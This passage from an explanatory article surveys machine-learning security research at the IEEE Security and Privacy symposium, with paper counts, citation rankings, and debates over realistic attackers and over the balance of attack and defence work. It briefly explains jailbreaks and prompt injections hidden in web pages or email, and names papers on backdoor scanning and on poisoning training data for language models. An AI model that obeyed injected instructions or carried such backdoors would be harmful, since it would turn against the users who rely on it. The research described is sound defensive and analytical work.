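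The subject also got a meeting of its own in 2018, when the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop took place alongside the symposium.

### Later work and citations

In 2022 Carlini and another group of co-authors changed how researchers score membership inference with *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They argued that average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy risk. An attack that identifies 2 percent of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else is only 50.5 percent accurate, but those members have lost their privacy. An attack that is right 55 percent of the time about everybody scores higher, yet may not identify anyone with certainty. The paper proposed counting how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as one in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, but the group's own attack, which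 still uses shadow models, did much better.

Defences have continued to fail in the way distillation did. In 2025 Milad Nasr and co-authors reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to recent defences for language models could get past most of them.

The papers of 2016 to 2019 are among the most cited in computer security. *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* ranks papers from leading security conferences by how far their citations exceed the average for their year. Early in 2025, Carlini and Wagner's paper was second, with 10,260 citations, and the paper by Shokri and colleagues was tenth, with 5,244. The paper by Papernot and colleagues was 25th, with 3,955, even though its defence had been broken years before. *Neural Cleanse* and both 2019 papers on collaborative learning were in the top 60. Their lead over other security papers probably comes partly from machine-learning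 researchers, who publish far more papers than security researchers and also cite this work.

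## How much of the programme is now about machine learning, and what do critics say of it?

About one in six papers at the 2025 symposium attacked, defended or audited a machine-learning system. In 2020 the figure was closer to one in 25, although the two counts used different rules. The programme more than doubled in size over those five years, so the number of these papers grew faster than their share.

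### Counting the papers

Nobody seems to have published yearly figures for machine learning's share of the programme, but the total numbers of papers are available. In *Unveiling the Sentinels*, Niu, Xue and Pöpper (2023) collected the papers accepted by leading conferences, including 60 from the symposium in 2017, 82 in 2019 (two fewer than the committee accepted) and 147 in 2022. IEEE's (2025) table of contents for the 2025 proceedings lists 255, more than four times the 2017 total. The organisers wrote in the 2026 call that the number was still growing substantially every year.

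By a rough count based on titles, 40 of the 255 papers in 2025, or 16 percent, were about machine-learning security. The count leaves out surveys of what people think about AI products. About a dozen more papers are borderline, such as a study of voice cloning and a method for running a language model without revealing the user's input. Including all of them would raise the share to about 20 percent.

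Counting by session name alone gives a lower figure because it misses papers in other sessions. Four sessions in 2025 had "ML" or "LLM" (large language model) in their names. Each had eight papers, and one of the 32 was a survey of users. Another nine ML-security papers appeared elsewhere. Three were in "Software Supply Chain Security", including one on an attack that extracts data from models that write code and another on an attack that stops language models from detecting flaws in the code they are checking. Others were in sessions on hardware, audio and video, wireless devices and cryptographic proofs.

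A stricter count covers the earlier years 2019 to 2021. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found 88 papers on attacks against learning systems, or defences against such attacks, in the proceedings of the big four security conferences. The other three are USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

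| Conference | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Share over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE symposium | 3 of 84 | 4 of 104 | 5 of 115 | 4.0% |
| USENIX Security | 6 of 113 | 8 of 157 | 24 of 246 | 7.4% |
| ACM CCS | 10 of 149 | 10 of 121 | 9 of 196 | 6.2% |
| NDSS | 4 of 89 | 2 of 88 | 3 of 87 | 3.4% |

These figures are low partly because Apruzzese and colleagues left out several kinds of work, including broad analyses, secure computation and federated learning (a form of collaborative learning). That is probably why their list omits the 2019 paper by Melis and colleagues. Similar exclusions would cut the 2025 count from 40 papers to about 25, or 10 percent of the programme. That is still more than double the symposium's share in 2021, so looser counting explains only part of the increase.

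The table also shows that the symposium did not lead its rivals, since USENIX Security had already reached almost 10 percent in 2021. The symposium's overall growth is not unusual either. NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026, compared with the 83 that Niu and colleagues list for 2022.

### From image classifiers to language models

Most of the early papers attacked programs that classify images. Apruzzese and colleagues found that more than 75 percent of the 2019 papers at the four conferences used image data in their experiments. By 2021 the figure had fallen to about 50 percent, and more papers dealt with speech, graphs and games.

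By 2025 language models were the most common target, the subject of about 12 of that year's 40 ML-security papers. Another seven concern other generative systems, mostly image generators. Such systems take instructions in ordinary language, which gives attackers new options. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads for someone else.

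Two of the 2025 papers jailbreak image generators. Another, *Fun-tuning*, develops prompt injections against proprietary models through the service that lets customers train those models further on their own data. *DataSentinel* tries to detect prompt injections. Dawn Song, who co-wrote it, had presented the worm-signature generator Polygraph at the symposium 20 years earlier.

Older kinds of attack still appear on the programme, with new targets. One 2025 paper poisons the data used to train a model on which answers people prefer. *BAIT* scans language models for backdoors, as *Neural Cleanse* did for image classifiers in 2019. Another paper shows how tampering with a model's pre-training can make membership inference more effective.

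For 2026, IEEE S&P's *Accepted Artifacts* lists 54 papers whose authors shared code or data. The list covers only part of the programme and may not be typical of it, so it cannot be used to calculate machine learning's share for the year, but it continues the trend towards the subject. The papers include a review of how well language models resist jailbreaks, a method for carrying safety training over to models that customers have trained further, and work on prompt injections hidden in sound. *WebCloak* instead protects websites from AI agents that copy their contents.

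### Topics, chairs and a separate conference

IEEE TCSP's 2026 call for papers has four machine-learning entries, which cover new attacks, the integrity and availability of learning systems, the privacy of the data in them, and ways to verify their security and privacy properties. Machine learning is the only subject in the list with several entries under a shared label. Cryptography and hardware security have one entry each, though each fills several sessions.

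Researchers known for this work have also led the programme committee. According to IEEE TCSP's list of officers, Vitaly Shmatikov, who co-wrote the 2017 membership-inference paper, was a programme chair in 2015 and 2016. Alina Oprea, who helped extend poisoning attacks to linear regression, held the post in 2020 and 2021. Nicolas Papernot, lead author of the distillation defence paper, held it in 2026, and IEEE S&P's *Organizing Committee* lists Oprea as that year's general chair.

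These appointments show that the symposium accepts the subject, but they are poor evidence that the chairs brought it in. Between 2019 and 2021, a period that includes both of Oprea's years, the share in the stricter count rose only from 3.6 to 4.3 percent. Some of the established security researchers who took up the subject had also chaired the programme long before they wrote the landmark papers. David Wagner chaired it in 2003 and 2004, and Patrick McDaniel, a co-author of the distillation paper, in 2007 and 2008.

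Since 2023, IEEE has also held a separate meeting on the subject, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counts it among the top venues, alongside the symposium. Because researchers can also send their papers there, the symposium's programme shows only part of the field's growth.

### Do real attackers behave like the ones in the papers?

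Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, think that much of this research no longer reflects real attacks. They mainly argue that a model is only one part of a larger system, and that an attacker will use the easiest method that gets past the whole system.

Spam on Facebook is one of their examples. Research papers often imagine a single classifier that reads a message and immediately shows the sender its verdict. On Facebook, several layers of checks look at more than the message, and a spammer may not learn the outcome until much later, if at all. Each spam post earns very little, so a professional spammer has to send many, usually with automated tools. That behaviour looks different from an ordinary user's, however well the spammer disguises each post.

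The group also studied 100 phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) that had confused a security company's image-based detector. The attackers had blurred or cropped company logos, covered parts of the page, or misspelt words, as in "Passwrd". None of these tricks requires computing a gradient. The researchers admit that they cannot be certain how the attackers made each page. The sample may also be biased, because pages that fooled the detector completely might never have reached the researchers.

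A third case concerns how papers measure the effort an attack takes, which many do by counting the queries an attacker sends to the model. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages until seven detectors missed all of them, and organisers ranked the successful teams by how few queries they had used. The winning pair used 320 queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A lone contestant used 608 and came third, but had finished by day 12. The query count therefore did not reflect differences in time and expertise. The number of days is also a doubtful measure, because the winners said they had waited to see how their rivals did.

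The 88 conference papers look quite different from these cases. Among them, 89 percent considered only neural networks, and 63 percent used images. Only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20 percent ran experiments on a system in real use. Two of the 12 symposium papers ran such experiments, both on speech recognition.

Defenders of the research can reply that security has to allow for better attackers than today's, as the failure of distillation showed. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar point. The reviewer thought it reasonable to study defences against attackers who can only query a model, but not to rely on a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it.

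The researchers accepted the distinction but complained that committees may reject a defence merely because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge, even when such attackers are the likely ones. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their title suggests. They want each paper to say what the attacker knows about the whole system and what resources the attack would require, but they do not want researchers to stop studying powerful attackers.

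The criticism also rests on papers from before the spread of chatbots. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot needs no gradients and no copy of the model, so the attack takes little effort, which Apruzzese and colleagues say real attackers prefer. The 2025 programme included a large-scale study of misused GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), an examination of app stores for language models, and attacks that steal prompts already in public use. These papers partly answer the criticism because they deal with products that people use. It is harder to tell from the titles whether the other attacks in the programme are realistic.

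### Does the field favour attacks over defences?

Zhang complains instead that researchers get more credit for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. The evidence comes from 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which review and organise a body of research. Half come from the symposium, including two accepted for 2026. Zhang sorted the works these papers cite into 644 attacks and 518 defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

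The ratio of attack papers to defence papers was higher at security conferences, at 2.1 to 1, and was 3 to 1 at the symposium. Two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published slightly more papers on defences than on attacks. Zhang infers that security researchers as a group prefer attacks.

One proposed reason is that reviewers judge the two kinds of paper by different standards. An attack can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and data sets, withstand attackers who adapt to it, and keep the model accurate and fast. Even a defence that meets these standards may fail later. Companies also tend to keep their own protections secret, so published research covers attacks more fully than defences.

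The explanation is plausible, but the ratios depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, of attacks on models that the attacker can only query, cites 172 attacks and five defences. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Together, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, counting duplicates, or 1.4 attacks per defence. Leaving out the review of query-only attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, while leaving out the one on guaranteed defences raises it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews may not represent everything the field publishes.

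Counts of whole programmes show a weaker preference for attacks, or none. Apruzzese and colleagues classed 64 of their 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 as attacks, but only seven of the symposium's 12. Judging by their titles, the 2025 machine-learning papers include roughly 17 attacks, 17 defences and six that are neither. Four of the eight papers in the session called "ML Attacks" were defences.

Security research as a whole does not seem to favour attacks either. In *Who Shares What?*, Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026) used a language model to label the abstracts of talks given between 2014 and 2022 at ten conferences, including the big four. Defensive talks outnumbered offensive ones at every conference except DEFCON, a hacker convention. The labels matched human judgement in 92.4 percent of the 264 abstracts the researchers checked. If papers on machine learning do lean towards attacks,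 a general preference for attacks among security researchers probably does not fully explain it.

Studying attacks first can also be justified, because researchers who don't yet know how a system fails may build defences that give users false confidence. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for well-studied ones such as adversarial examples and membership inference, and points out that the gap in the cited works widened between 2017 and 2022, while the field was maturing. In those well-studied areas, researchers may learn less from another attack than from a defence that works.

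Publishing more defence papers might still not make systems much safer. Some existing defences slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware, and making them usable rarely produces a conference paper. Zhang therefore wants the field to reward engineering and deployment as well, but does not say how conferences or funders should do it.
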